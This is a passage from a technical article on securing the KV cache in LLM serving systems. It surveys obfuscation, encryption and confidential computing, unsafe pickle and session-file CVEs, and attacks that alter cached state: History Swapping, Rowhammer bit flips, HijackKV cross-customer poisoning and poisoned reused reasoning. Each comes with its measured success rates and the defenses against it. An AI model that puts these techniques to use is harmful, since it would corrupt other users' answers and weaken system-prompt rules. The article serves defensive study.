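To use the block, the server first reverses S. The mask contains numbers much larger than any normal key, so the server can find where each row of the mask ended up and subtract that row. It doesn't have to reverse the shuffle, because attention outputs a weighted sum over tokens. That sum is the same in any order as long as each key stays with its value, and each key already encodes its token's position.

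M cancels out during attention, because the model multiplies its queries by the transposed inverse of M:

(qM⁻ᵀ) · (kM) = q · k

As an example with single numbers instead of matrices, suppose q = 2, k = 3 and M = 5. Dividing the query by M gives 0.4 and multiplying the key by M gives 15, so their product is still 6. A second matrix transforms the values, and the layer's output weights cancel its effect. The operator builds both matrices into the model's weights beforehand, so they add no work per request. The matrix for the keys needs a special form to work with the rotations that many models use to encode position.

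For Llama-3.1-8B, the remaining work per block, compared with computing the block's keys again, is

(16³ + 2 × 16² × 128) / (16 × 128 × 4,096) ≈ 0.83%.

The measured overhead was higher. A run of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, took 10,135 seconds instead of 9,797, an increase of 3.45%. Across the six models, the increase ranged from 2.9% to 10.2% and was largest for the smallest model. An optimized version might have less overhead, since this was a plain research implementation and each question required only one token of output, so scrambling was a large share of the work. But Luo and colleagues did not measure the overhead in a production engine such as vLLM. No model's MMLU score changed.

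Text recovered from the scrambled state scored between 0.04 and 0.09 in the main tests, no better than random text. Adding random noise to the state was far less effective. On Llama-3.2-1B, noise lowered the MMLU score from 0.335 to 0.262, and the calibrated attack still recovered text with a similarity of 0.97 to 1.00.

These results show that KV-Cloak stops the three attacks in the study, but not that it would resist every other attack. Standard ciphers such as AES have withstood decades of public attempts to break them. KV-Cloak changes the shuffle with every block but reuses its other secrets, so an attacker who collects many blocks has more to work with. It also can't detect whether someone has altered a block. KV-Cloak is worth considering where ordinary encryption proves too slow, but it isn't a substitute where encryption is practical.

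### What encryption and protected hardware cover

Luo and colleagues reject AES as too slow for caches of tens or hundreds of gigabytes, but they compare KV-Cloak's performance only with an unprotected server. For state on disk, their view seems too pessimistic, since OpenAI already encrypts the keys and values it stores there. Suppose one processor core can decrypt 5 billion bytes per second. The 128 MiB of a 1,024-token prefix then takes

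134,217,728 / (5 × 10⁹) seconds ≈ 27 ms,

while a cache hit of that length saves about 68 ms on an L40S GPU. Reuse is still worthwhile, and four cores would reduce the delay to about 7 ms. Direct transfers between machines are harder to encrypt, because RDMA is fast precisely because it avoids the processor. An operator has to measure the cost there, or encrypt in the network hardware.

Ordinary encryption protects the state only until the server uses it, because attention needs the decrypted keys and values. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, would remove the need to decrypt the state but is far too slow. Confidential computing instead processes the state in a secure enclave that even the machine's administrator can't inspect. A customer can check which software the enclave is running before sending it any encryption keys or prompts.

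| Protection | Copied disk or file | Tapped network link | Memory read during use | Altered state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption | Protects a removed drive, but not files on a running machine that an intruder controls | No protection | No protection | Not reliably detected |
| Encrypted connection | No protection | Protects | No protection | Detected in transit only |
| Authenticated encryption of each entry | Protects while the key is secret | Protects while the key is secret | No protection | Detected when the server opens the entry |
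| KV-Cloak | Stops the three tested attacks | Stops the three tested attacks | Little protection, since the altered weights are in the same memory | Not detected |
| Confidential computing | Protects only if the software encrypts what it writes | Protects only if the software encrypts what it sends | Protects against the administrator and other programs | Protects the isolated memory, but not files outside it |

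Confidential computing can't protect customers from a fault in the software inside the enclave, as the intrusion at NEAR AI showed. It also doesn't hide cache hits from a customer who measures how long answers take.

Many clusters lack basic protection on their internal network. According to vLLM's *Security*, all communication between machines, including KV cache transfers, is insecure by default and needs an isolated network. vLLM also relies on PyTorch's networking features, which send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere without checks. Anyone who gains access to the internal network may be able to read the state sent over it.

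### When loading state runs an attacker's code

An attacker who can send data to a server may be able to run code on it without reading the cache. The server must decode each message or file before using it, and some decoders can run code that the sender has hidden in the data.

The best-known example is pickle, a standard Python format for saving objects. A pickle file contains data and instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries out those instructions while loading the file. For this reason, CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, strongly discourages using pickle.

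Several parts of vLLM and SGLang decoded pickle data from the network without checking who sent it. The table lists these flaws and two in the saved session files of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally.

| Flaw | Affected software | Access the attacker needed | Possible result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-29783 | vLLM with Mooncake | Network access to the transfer service | Running code on the server | Version 0.8.0 |
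| CVE-2025-32444 | vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 with Mooncake | Network access to the transfer service | Running code on the server | Version 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2025-47277 | vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 with PyNcclPipe and the older engine | Network access to a service meant to be private | Unsafe decoding of outside data | Version 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2026-3060 | SGLang 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 with separate encoder machines | Network access, no login | Running code on the server | Version 0.5.10 |
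| CVE-2026-43629 | llama.cpp, restoring a saved KV cache | Write access to the save directory | Corrupted memory, possibly running code | Restrict write access; confirm that the build has a patch |
| CVE-2026-43630 | llama.cpp, restoring saved recurrent state | Write access to the save directory | Memory contents in the server's logs | Build b8487 |

The two Mooncake flaws affect the connection that carries the KV cache between machines. Averlon's *CVE-2025-29783* rates the first 9.1 out of 10 for severity. NVD's *CVE-2025-32444 Detail* describes pickle data on unsecured connections in later versions, so fixing the first flaw did not remove the problem. In both cases, the service listened on every network interface, which made it easier for an attacker to reach.

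Operators who used PyNcclPipe, another way to transfer the cache, may have believed they had prevented this by setting a private address for the service. NVD's *CVE-2025-47277 Detail* explains that PyTorch listened on all interfaces regardless of that setting. It is therefore worth testing from another network whether a port is reachable instead of relying on the configuration.

CVE-2026-3060 is in the part of SGLang that runs encoders, which process images and other media, on separate machines. This part doesn't carry the KV cache, but an attacker who can run code in a serving process can read whatever that process handles. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3060* (2026) lists a severity of 9.8. Operators should upgrade to a release after 0.5.22, which also avoids the later code-execution flaw.

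In July 2026, CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws, all then unpatched. They concern adapters, model weights and other functions, not cached state. In one, the server blocked a list of unsafe pickle operations, but the list was incomplete, so an attacker could get around it. SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle with msgpack, a format designed to carry data, but pickle was still on by default for messages between the engine's processes. CERT/CC recommends setting `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` to false. Operators of newer versions should check the current default.

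Avoiding pickle is not enough to make loading safe, since neither of the llama.cpp flaws involves it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-43629 Detail* (2026), llama.cpp didn't properly check sizes when it restored a saved KV cache, so a malicious file could overwrite other parts of memory. The entry lists a severity of 9.2.

It is also unclear which builds are safe from this flaw. NVD lists builds up to b9058 as affected, but Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, found it still unpatched in build b9445 on June 1 and have published their own patch. Debian's *CVE-2026-43629* lists the status of its own package as undetermined. Until an operator confirms that a build contains a fix, it is safest not to restore any session file that another user or program could have written.

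The flaw in recurrent state is less serious. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43630* rates the possible loss of confidentiality as low, with no effect on integrity, though the leaked memory addresses could help with another attack. Debian's *CVE-2026-43630* lists the flaw as fixed. Red Hat recommends allowing only authorized users and processes to write to the save directory, which also helps against the more serious flaw.

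### Choices for an operator

The format for stored state can be simple, because an entry needs only arrays of numbers and a short description. It doesn't need to be able to rebuild arbitrary Python objects. The server already knows the model's layers, heads and number format, so it can calculate how large an entry should be and reject an entry of any other size before allocating memory.

Machines that exchange state should prove their identity to each other, for example with certificates on both sides of an encrypted connection. A firewall can limit the transfer ports to those machines. If RDMA traffic can't be encrypted at an acceptable speed, it should run on a dedicated network that customers' programs can't reach. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* tells users to encrypt data they send over a network and makes the operator responsible for separating tenants.

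Stored entries also need protection against replacement, since an attacker may be able to write to a disk without controlling any of the servers. The server can calculate a tag when it saves an entry:

tag = HMAC(secret key; state, cache key, tenant, model version, adapter, number format, expiry time)

When the system loads an entry, it recalculates the tag and compares it with the stored one before decoding anything. It must use the tenant and model of the current request for this calculation, not the values written in the file. The check then fails if a file was copied from one tenant's folder to another's, or if the state was saved before the model's weights changed. Authenticated encryption can do the same job while also hiding the contents.

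With an HMAC, every machine that can check a tag can also create one. In a large cluster, a digital signature is safer, because only the prefill machines need the private key and the others can check signatures with a public one. Either method shows that the entry came from a key holder and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the state is correct, because an intruder who controls a prefill machine can sign anything.

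If a check fails, the server should discard the entry and process the prompt again. The server can always recreate a cache entry this way, so there is no reason to repair it or load it with a warning. The server should also report the failure to the security team, since it may be the first sign of tampering.

Expiry times limit how much text a thief can find. Some caches reset an entry's expiry time whenever a request uses it, so an operator who writes state to disk should also set a maximum age that applies no matter how often the entry is used. When a customer deletes a conversation, the operator also has to delete its cached state, including the state of the model's answers and any copies in shared stores or backups.

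Finding every copy of a tenant's cached state is difficult, but an operator can avoid the search by encrypting each tenant's entries with a separate key. Destroying the key makes all of that tenant's stored copies unreadable at once, as long as no backup of the key exists. The server still has to clear any state it has already decrypted into GPU memory.

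## Detecting cached state that has been altered

Cached state can also change in GPU memory, where the encryption of stored files no longer protects it. If that happens, the logged prompt still looks right and the model's weights still pass their integrity check, but the model computes its answer from the altered state. Scanning prompts for malicious text doesn't help, because the text is unchanged.

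### What a changed number does

A layer's attention output is a weighted average of the cached values, so changing a value shifts the output in proportion to the token's weight. Suppose a token receives a tenth of the attention, and one number in its value changes from 2 to −2. The matching number in the output then shifts by

0.1 × (−2 − 2) = −0.4.

Changing a key alters the weights instead. If the change raises the token's score by 1, its weight goes from 0.1 to

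0.1e / (0.9 + 0.1e) ≈ 0.23,

and the combined weight of all the other tokens falls from 0.9 to 0.77.

A small change to cached keys or values often has no visible effect, because the model still chooses the same next token. It can alter that choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too, because the model is continuing from a different text. The model also computes the keys and values of new tokens from the altered ones, so the change also affects cache entries that were not tampered with.

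### Overwriting or damaging the cache

State injection makes a model continue from state that it did not compute from the text it appears to have been given. Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, tested a direct form called History Swapping. They asked four Qwen 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to explain espresso extraction. Partway through each answer, they overwrote part of the cache with state that the same model had computed while explaining the life of a star.

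The answer changed topic from coffee to stars in 64 of 324 configurations, or about 20%. All 64 had overwritten every layer of the model, and altering a quarter of the layers never changed the topic. The combinations of settings imply that 108 configurations overwrote every layer, so about 59% of those changed the topic.

Some answers switched to stars immediately and stayed on that topic, while others drifted back to coffee. In one run, the model wrote about 800 more tokens on coffee before it switched, so a normal-looking continuation doesn't prove that the state is intact. Other runs collapsed into repetition. One answer that had moved on to nebulae and black holes still ended with a summary table about espresso, apparently because the untouched part of the cache preserved the plan for it.

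The attacker needs to read and write the cache, either in storage or while it moves between machines. That access is realistic for an administrator or an intruder in a shared store, but not for an ordinary customer. Authenticating cache entries stops the attack in both places. The experiment used only one pair of topics and one model family. It shows that replaced state can redirect an answer, but not that an attacker can dictate what the answer says.

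Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, damaged cached keys instead of replacing whole stretches of state. They call this malicious token injection, although it adds no tokens. They added random noise to the keys, erased some of them, or rotated them. If a change to a key has length ε, the token's attention score can change by at most

‖q‖ × ε / √d,

where ‖q‖ is the length of the query. The formula limits the direct effect within one layer. It doesn't guarantee a small effect on the answer, since later layers can amplify the difference.

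The measured damage varied widely between tasks. Under the same strong disturbance, accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by more than 23%, while the score for finding answers in a passage fell from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100. Mild disturbances did not change the success rate of AI agents. These tests used older models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, and they show that disturbing cached state can damage results but do not show that an attacker can control them.

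Hossain and colleagues also tried three simple defenses: clearing part of the cache periodically, ignoring random entries, and smoothing sudden changes. Accuracy on Llama 2 was 60% with each defense and also 60% under attack with no defense, so this test can't show that any of them works. The attacker again needs write access to the cache, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a well-isolated service may not allow it.

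### Flipping a single bit

*CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes a much smaller change, flipping one bit in one cached value while a model answers a multiple-choice or classification question. The paper tested the attack on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for the task. The models gave the answer the attacker wanted in 97% to 100% of cases, whatever the question was. The attacker had to know which published model the service was based on, but didn't need the fine-tuned weights.

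The result is narrow because the model only had to choose from a few fixed answers. Steering it to one of four options is far easier than making it write a particular paragraph. The flip also affects only the request in progress, and the next one starts from clean state.

Most of the tests changed the bit in software, but Al Nahian and colleagues also report a physical test with one model on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. They used Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighboring rows. The physical flip also produced the chosen answer. They don't report how many attempts it took to place a request's state in a vulnerable memory location, which would largely determine how practical the attack is.

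Whether such flips are possible depends on the type of memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first ones on a GPU, eight in total on an A6000, but none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000 and three related workstation cards, all of which use GDDR6 memory. Their technique produced no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested or on the GPUs they tested with HBM, the stacked memory in large data-center GPUs such as the A100.

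The standard protection is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards it corrects one wrong bit in a small group and detects two, but it can miss three. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 detected errors and one silent corruption on the A6000. A detected error stops every program on that card, so an attacker is far more likely to crash the service than to alter an answer unnoticed. They also showed, in a test where the attacker was the GPU's only user, that an attacker could take over the host computer despite ECC, and would then have no need to tamper with the cache.

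All of these hardware attacks require the attacker to run their own program on the GPU, which a customer who only sends prompts can't do. The exposed operators are those who let strangers run programs on shared workstation-class GPUs, especially with ECC off. Some cloud providers offer these GPUs with ECC off. According to a security notice from OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, NVIDIA's updated guidance on GPUThor has no CVE number. A scanner that looks only for CVE numbers will miss it.

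### One bad block, many answers

One flipped bit in a shared cache block can affect every request that reads the block. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured this in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) by changing bits in software on a vLLM server. In 2,400 trials on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, they flipped each of the 16 bits of a stored number in turn.

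In 79% of the trials, the bit flip changed at least one answer but the text stayed coherent. In one example, "oxygen" appeared where the answer should have been "helium". The flip had no effect in 14% of trials, and in 7% it produced gibberish, which simple monitoring would catch. Depending on the bit, a flip changed between 20% and 92% of the answers that used the block. Requests with a different beginning were unaffected in all 120 trials that checked for this, so an operator monitoring average quality across the whole service could easily miss the problem.

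The damage also didn't fade. Yamamoto and Matsuura followed 240 corrupted blocks through 100 later requests each, and the share of changed answers stayed constant. vLLM keeps frequently used blocks and never rewrites them, so a busy system prompt can stay corrupt for a long time. If 200 requests a minute read the bad block for 30 minutes, it affects the computation of

200 × 30 = 6,000 answers.

In traffic records from one large provider, blocks of system prompts were still being reused after as long as 1,200 minutes, so thirty minutes is not an extreme assumption.

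A changed answer can still be correct, so a November 2026 follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026), measured how often a flip turns a correct answer into a wrong one. It used the same model and tested two kinds of flip that leave the text coherent, each at 30 random places in the shared state. The table shows the results for one kind, and the results for the other were very similar. The last column applies these rates to the 6,000 answers, assuming all would otherwise have been correct.

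| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm | Wrong answers out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% | 17 |
| Difficult multiple-choice questions | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% | 228 |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% | 19 |

The number of changed answers is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Most changes to a program are harmless because it can be written in many correct ways, but a changed short factual answer is usually wrong. Running the programming problems in different batches, without any flip, changed 11% of the answers and made none wrong.

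Some of the harm is also less serious or easier to notice than the table suggests. By Yamamoto and Matsuura's reading, the 59% for trivia would be 47% if misspelled and reworded answers counted as correct. Nearly half of the wrong multiple-choice answers lacked the required closing tag, which a format check would catch. The programming figure comes from only four problems, and the data are consistent with no harm.

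Nearly all the harmful changes occurred on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong anyway. Yamamoto and Matsuura identified these questions by asking each one 16 times with some randomness and no flip. They made up 11% of the trivia questions but accounted for every harmful change in that set. An operator can run the same test on typical requests to estimate how much damage a bad block could do. The wrong answers also look like the model's ordinary mistakes, so monitoring answers is unlikely to reveal the cause.

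One test examined the model's rules instead of its knowledge, using a system prompt that told it to refuse medical questions. After 11 of the 30 flips, the model refused at least one such question but then made a medical claim, for example that redness can indicate an infection that needs treatment. This happened in only 12 of 2,670 answers, all to the same two questions. The result is weak evidence of a general safety problem, but it shows that damage to a system prompt's state can weaken a rule even when its text is intact.

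Nobody has shown a physical attack on a long-lived shared block. The attacker would have to get a specific block onto a vulnerable spot in memory, and CacheTrap did this only with the short-lived state of a single request. Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the problem to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and proposed a fix, which the maintainers declined because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. Yamamoto and Matsuura later raised their severity rating from 1.8 to 5.3 out of 10, mainly because a bit flip can turn every answer into gibberish. They rate the silent changes alone at 2.5.

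The maintainers' view is reasonable for servers that use HBM or don't run strangers' programs. Memory faults can also occur without an attacker, but *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that random faults in the KV cache reduced accuracy only modestly and generally did less harm than faults in the weights.

### Checking a block before the model uses it

The proposed fix compares checksums when the server schedules a request. Once a block is complete, the server stores a SHA-256 hash of its contents with the block's other records. This hash is separate from the cache key, which covers the text but not the numbers computed from it. At every later cache hit, the server hashes the contents again. If the result differs, it discards the block and runs prefill for that text.

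In the earlier study, this check caught all 120 flips that Yamamoto and Matsuura introduced and raised no false alarm in 3,000 normal requests. With the check, an altered block can reach at most one batch of requests, however long it stays in the cache. With a batch of 32, the flip from the example would reach 32 answers instead of 6,000. At the rate for the multiple-choice questions, about one of those 32 answers would become wrong.

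The overhead was too small to measure, at 13.8 tokens per second with the check and 13.7 without it. That result is unlikely to hold on an ordinary server. The test ran one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share the same memory. Elsewhere, the server has to copy each block to the processor first, as Yamamoto and Matsuura point out. Suppose one processor core can hash 2 billion bytes per second. For the 128 MiB of a 1,024-token prefix, the hashing alone takes

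134,217,728 / (2 × 10⁹) seconds ≈ 67 ms,

and a cache hit of that length saves only about 68 ms on an L40S GPU. Checking every hit this way would cancel almost the whole benefit of the cache. A faster hash would help, and so would checking each block once per batch instead of once per request. Hashing on the GPU is the most promising option, since an A100 can read that much memory in about 0.09 ms.

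The check runs when a request hits the cache, not each time the model reads the block, so a flip that occurs while the model is generating answers can still alter them. If the state was already wrong when the server calculated the first hash, it will keep passing the check.

### Checksums, error-correcting memory and recomputation

An operator can also rely on ECC, or discard and recompute shared blocks at fixed intervals. The three methods deal with different causes of damage.

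| Method | Bit flips in memory | State overwritten by a program | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum at each cache hit | Detects any single flip that is present when the check runs | Detects it, unless the attacker can also replace the checksum | Reading and hashing the block at each hit |
| ECC | Corrects one wrong bit in a group, detects two, can miss three | Doesn't detect it | On GDDR6 cards, 6.25% of memory and up to 10% of speed |
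| Recomputation at intervals | Removes the damage at the next interval, without a warning | Removes the damage at the next interval, without a warning | Prefill for each shared text at each interval |

ECC can't detect History Swapping because the memory calculates new check bits for whatever a program writes. ECC still protects the model's weights and everything else on the GPU, so turning it on is the best first step on a card that supports it. Many GDDR cards have it off by default.

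Recomputation takes little GPU time when only a few texts are in heavy use. Recomputing the cached state of a 1,024-token system prompt once a minute uses 68 ms of GPU time each minute, or about 0.1% of the total, and limits the damage in the example to 200 answers. With 100 such prompts, it would use 11%. The server can't easily use the new copy to test the old one, because GPU arithmetic can give slightly different results each time. An exact comparison would raise false alarms, and one that allows small differences could miss the small changes that leave answers coherent.

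The checksum can stop an intruder who can write to the server's own records only if it is a keyed tag, like the one for stored entries, and the intruder can't access the key. SGLang's optional transfer checksum doesn't help here because it covers state only during transfer between machines.

Besides these methods, a server still needs a check for mistakes in its own bookkeeping. *KVGuard* (2026) describes a tool that records which requests may use each block and which entries the server has filled. The tool covers all 29 known cache bugs from the histories of vLLM and SGLang, and it found eight new ones. It slowed answer generation by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang, so it is better suited to testing a release than to constant use. Like Cloudflare's block tags, it checks whether a request is reading the right block, so it would not detect a flipped bit inside that block.

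Every other attack in this section requires a way to change memory or stored files directly. *HijackKV* works through text instead, and a checksum can't detect the harmful state when the server itself computed it.

### What to do when a check fails

When the server replaces a bad block, it also has to discard every block that continues from it. Requests that read the bad block used it to compute the state of their own text, and vLLM caches that state too. Those later blocks pass their own checks because the server calculated their checksums after the damage. Their cache keys depend on the text, so they become available again as soon as the server repairs the first block.

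The operator also needs to know which answers to review. With a log of successful checks, the operator can limit the review to requests that used the block since its last successful check. For a service that gives medical or financial advice, it makes sense to run those requests again and compare the new answers with the original ones.

A single failure may be a random fault, but several on the same GPU suggest failing hardware or an attack. Lin and colleagues recommend watching for a sudden rise in ECC-corrected errors. The error count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so the operator should set an alarm well below that level and, when it goes off, move sensitive work to another machine.

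## Reusing state outside the text it was computed in

A cache entry can be wrong for the prompt that uses it even when it is exactly what the server computed. This happens when a server computes the state of a passage in one prompt and reuses it in another, where different text comes before the passage. Some influence from the first prompt then carries over into the second.

### Why a passage's state depends on earlier text

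From the second layer on, a token's keys and values contain information that attention drew from earlier tokens. As an example with single numbers instead of vectors, suppose a token enters the first layer as 1 and picks up 0.3 of an earlier token's value. If that value is 2, the token leaves the layer as

1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6,

and if the value is −2, it leaves as 0.4. If the second layer multiplies this by 3 to get the key, the server stores 4.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The server can later delete the earlier token and its cache entries, but the stored key keeps its value.

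Strict prefix caching avoids the problem because it reuses a passage's state only after the same earlier text.

*HijackKV* reports that putting other text before a passage changed its keys by about 50% on average and its values by about 25%. In a separate test with random noise, a change of 20% was enough to alter the model's output.

### Why servers reuse passages anyway

Suppose an application retrieves four passages of 1,000 tokens each. These can appear in 24 orders, and prefix caching can reuse all four only if their order and everything before them match an earlier prompt. Position-independent reuse looks up each passage by its own text, wherever it appears in the prompt. By the earlier estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, computing the state for all 4,000 tokens takes at least 180 ms, while loading it takes about 1.4 ms.

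Reused state was computed in different text and doesn't quite match the new text, so answers get worse even without an attacker. In *HijackKV*'s tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 73% of HotpotQA questions correctly when it computed everything afresh, but only 58% when 30% of the context came from reused state.

CacheBlend, the research design behind LMCache's reuse of passages, reduces this loss by recomputing some of the reused tokens in their new context. EPIC, another design, recomputes a different selection of tokens. Recomputing 10% of the reused tokens raised accuracy to 68% with CacheBlend and 66% with EPIC. Both were designed to reduce the quality loss caused by the mismatch, not to remove an influence that somebody introduced deliberately.

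### Changing another customer's answer through a shared passage

*HijackKV* describes an attacker with an ordinary account on a service that reuses the saved state of passages across customers. The attacker gets the service to compute the state of a commonly used passage, such as a company's FAQ, after their own text. When another customer's prompt contains the same passage, the server may load that state, and the model then gives the answer the attacker chose, even though the attacker's text isn't in the prompt. The attacker can't read or edit the cache, but in the main tests they have a copy of the same model.

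The researchers tested three models with about 8 billion parameters on four collections of questions, two of them medical. The affected state made up 30% of the victim's context, and the server recomputed 10% of it or none. The models gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, the questions and the recomputation method. The paper's headline success rate of 94% matches the average share of answers that changed in any way. The attacker's chosen answer appeared in about 90% of cases on average, and in 88% when the server used CacheBlend or EPIC.

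The next table shows how conditions affected the result on HotpotQA with CacheBlend. The model is Llama-3.1-8B except in the last two rows.

| Condition | Attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Standard test | 89% |
| Affected state is 10% of the context | 71% |
| Affected state is 50% of the context | 99% |
| Server recomputes 50% of the reused tokens | 38% |
| 2,048 tokens of unrelated text before the question | 46% |
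| Attack prepared on Llama-3.1-8B, used on Llama-3.3-70B | 38% |
| Attack prepared on Llama-3.1-8B, used on Llama-3.2-1B | 13% |

An attack can do damage even when it doesn't produce the answer the attacker wanted. On the 1-billion-parameter model, 90% of the answers changed, mostly to something else. In a programming test, affected state from shared instruction files spoiled 95.5% of the code completions.

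Contamination could also happen by accident. In one comparison, placing ordinary, unoptimized misinformation before a passage produced the chosen wrong answer 23.5% of the time. A customer who asks about a false article could therefore affect the answers others get about the genuine document next to it.

The researchers tried two defenses that delete suspicious cache entries, RobustKV and CachePrune (unrelated to the cache-sharing system of the same name described earlier). Even when these defenses deleted half the cache, the attack succeeded in 79% of cases. When the cache was compressed instead, the attack succeeded in 97% of cases, because compression keeps the entries that most influence the answer, including the attacker's.

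The attack depends heavily on what is already in the cache. The most exposed texts are those that a moderate number of people use, such as internal documents and shared code files, because very popular passages usually have a legitimate entry already and rare ones seldom come up again in another customer's prompt. The main tests assumed that the attacker's entry was already in place. They ran on the researchers' own machines, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed on a commercial service.

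### Influence from reasoning that the system discarded

The influence can also come from text that the model wrote itself. Some experimental systems save the state of past answers and load it when a similar question comes up, because it can improve the new answer. The model reasons before it answers, and the system saves only the answer's state and discards the reasoning and its cache entries. But the model computed the answer's state while attending to the reasoning, so that state retains some of the reasoning's influence.

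Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, showed that an attacker can exploit cache reuse through an ordinary chat interface, without access to the model, if they can add answers to a store that other users share. In tests on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 40% to 79% of later answers contained the attacker's error when the victim asked exactly the question the attacker had prepared for.

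To isolate the hidden influence, the researchers kept the visible answer the same and computed its state with and without the discarded reasoning. The state computed with the reasoning produced the attacker's error more often on every model and dataset. But the visible answer also contained the error, so the 79% figure doesn't measure the hidden influence alone.

The evidence is weaker for related questions, where the system retrieved the three most similar stored answers. The attack succeeded in 16% to 46% of programming tasks and 20% to 24% of science questions. The science questions have four options, so random guessing would pick the attacker's option 25% of the time, and these results show no clear effect. The researchers had also filled the store with only poisoned entries, so the system could not retrieve honest ones.

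Zhu and colleagues also ran HijackKV with a limited search budget. It succeeded in only 2% to 68% of cases across nine combinations of model and task, so the high rates in the original paper may not carry over to other uses.

A filter that searches text for injected instructions flagged only 1% of the stored answers. This is weak evidence about filters in general, because a wrong answer doesn't need to contain instructions, and a filter that checks facts might catch more. The researchers propose checking the prompt, reasoning and answer before storing any state. This would add moderation work, and they didn't test it.

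### What a log of the text leaves out

Normally, the text and the model's setup determine the state:

state = F(setup, visible text).

A reviewer who has the full prompt and knows the setup can recompute the state, apart from small numerical differences. A filter that reads the whole prompt has also read everything that the model's answer depends on. Strict prefix caching doesn't change this, but position-independent reuse adds another input:

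state = F(setup, visible text, text that preceded each reused passage when the server computed it).

An ordinary log doesn't contain the earlier text that the cached state was computed from. A filter can approve a harmless prompt even though the model is about to follow somebody else's instructions, carried in the cached state. If a customer complains, a reviewer who reruns the logged prompt without the cache may get a correct answer and dismiss the original one as a random error.

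Recomputing the whole prompt makes the state match the visible text again. This removes HijackKV's influence completely but loses the time saved by reuse, which is at least 180 ms for the four passages in the example. An operator could reserve full recomputation for requests where a wrong answer would have serious consequences. It could also recompute a random 1% of requests and compare the answers with those from reused state. Reuse without an attack also changes answers, so a difference wouldn't prove an attack, but a passage that repeatedly causes differences is worth inspecting.

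When the reasoning has been discarded, recomputing the state from the stored answer also removes the reasoning's hidden influence. Recomputing doesn't correct errors in the answer itself, and honest users lose any benefit they got from that influence.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to process each passage once on its own, with no customer's text before it, and store only that version. The state then depends on text that the log contains. A 1,000-token passage needs one extra run of about 45 ms, or less than half a millisecond per use if the server reuses the passage 100 times. *HijackKV* describes systems that work this way as less exposed, though it didn't test them. The loss of accuracy remains, because the stored state doesn't reflect the text around the passage.

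An operator that keeps ordinary position-independent reuse can instead log which entry each request used and the full text in which that entry was computed. The text takes up far less space than the state, so storage is a minor concern. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the log of one customer's request refers to another customer's prompt. That earlier prompt may also have contained reused passages, in which case a reviewer needs the text in which those were computed too.

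### How much partial recomputation helps

The HijackKV paper tests whether recomputing more tokens would stop the attack, using two methods to choose the tokens. One combines the rules that CacheBlend and EPIC use. The other chooses the tokens that receive the most attention from the user's question. The table lists overhead relative to the combined method at 20% recomputation.

| Tokens recomputed | Attack success, combined rules | Cost | Attack success, by attention | Cost |
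|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% | 1.00 | 49.5% | 1.15 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.84 | 35.5% | 2.06 |
| 60% | 29.0% | 2.63 | 22.5% | 2.97 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.53 | 13.0% | 4.02 |

If the work required by the combined method keeps rising at the same rate, it would reach about 4.4 when everything is recomputed. Recomputing 80% therefore saves only about a fifth of the work, and more than one attack in ten still succeeds. In a separate test, preparing for recomputation raised the attacker's success rate by up to 19%.

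A small amount of unsuitable state can be enough to make a model less accurate. Song and colleagues tested how well a model judged the tone of reviews after they mixed in state from a different configuration of the same model. Accuracy fell from 92% to 76% when a quarter of the reused text, 33 tokens, had the wrong state, and it fell no further when all of it did. If all the state had been wrong, recomputing three quarters of the tokens would therefore not have improved accuracy in that test.

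*HijackKV* also suggests rejecting an entry if it differs too much from a recomputed version. The researchers didn't test this rule, and a good threshold may be hard to find. Reuse changes keys by about 50% even without an attack, so a strict threshold would reject most entries, and a loose one could accept the attacker's.

### Recording what produced the state

The provenance of a cache entry is a record of the conditions under which the server computed it. Song and colleagues require that any difference in these conditions that changes the state also changes the cache key. If x is the text and c₁ and c₂ are two sets of conditions,

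state(x, c₁) ≠ state(x, c₂) implies key(x, c₁) ≠ key(x, c₂).

Cache keys must also differ whenever two requests aren't allowed to share cached state. One implementation for vLLM and SGLang does this by including in each key a hash of the adapter, the weights, the cache's number format and the cache salt.

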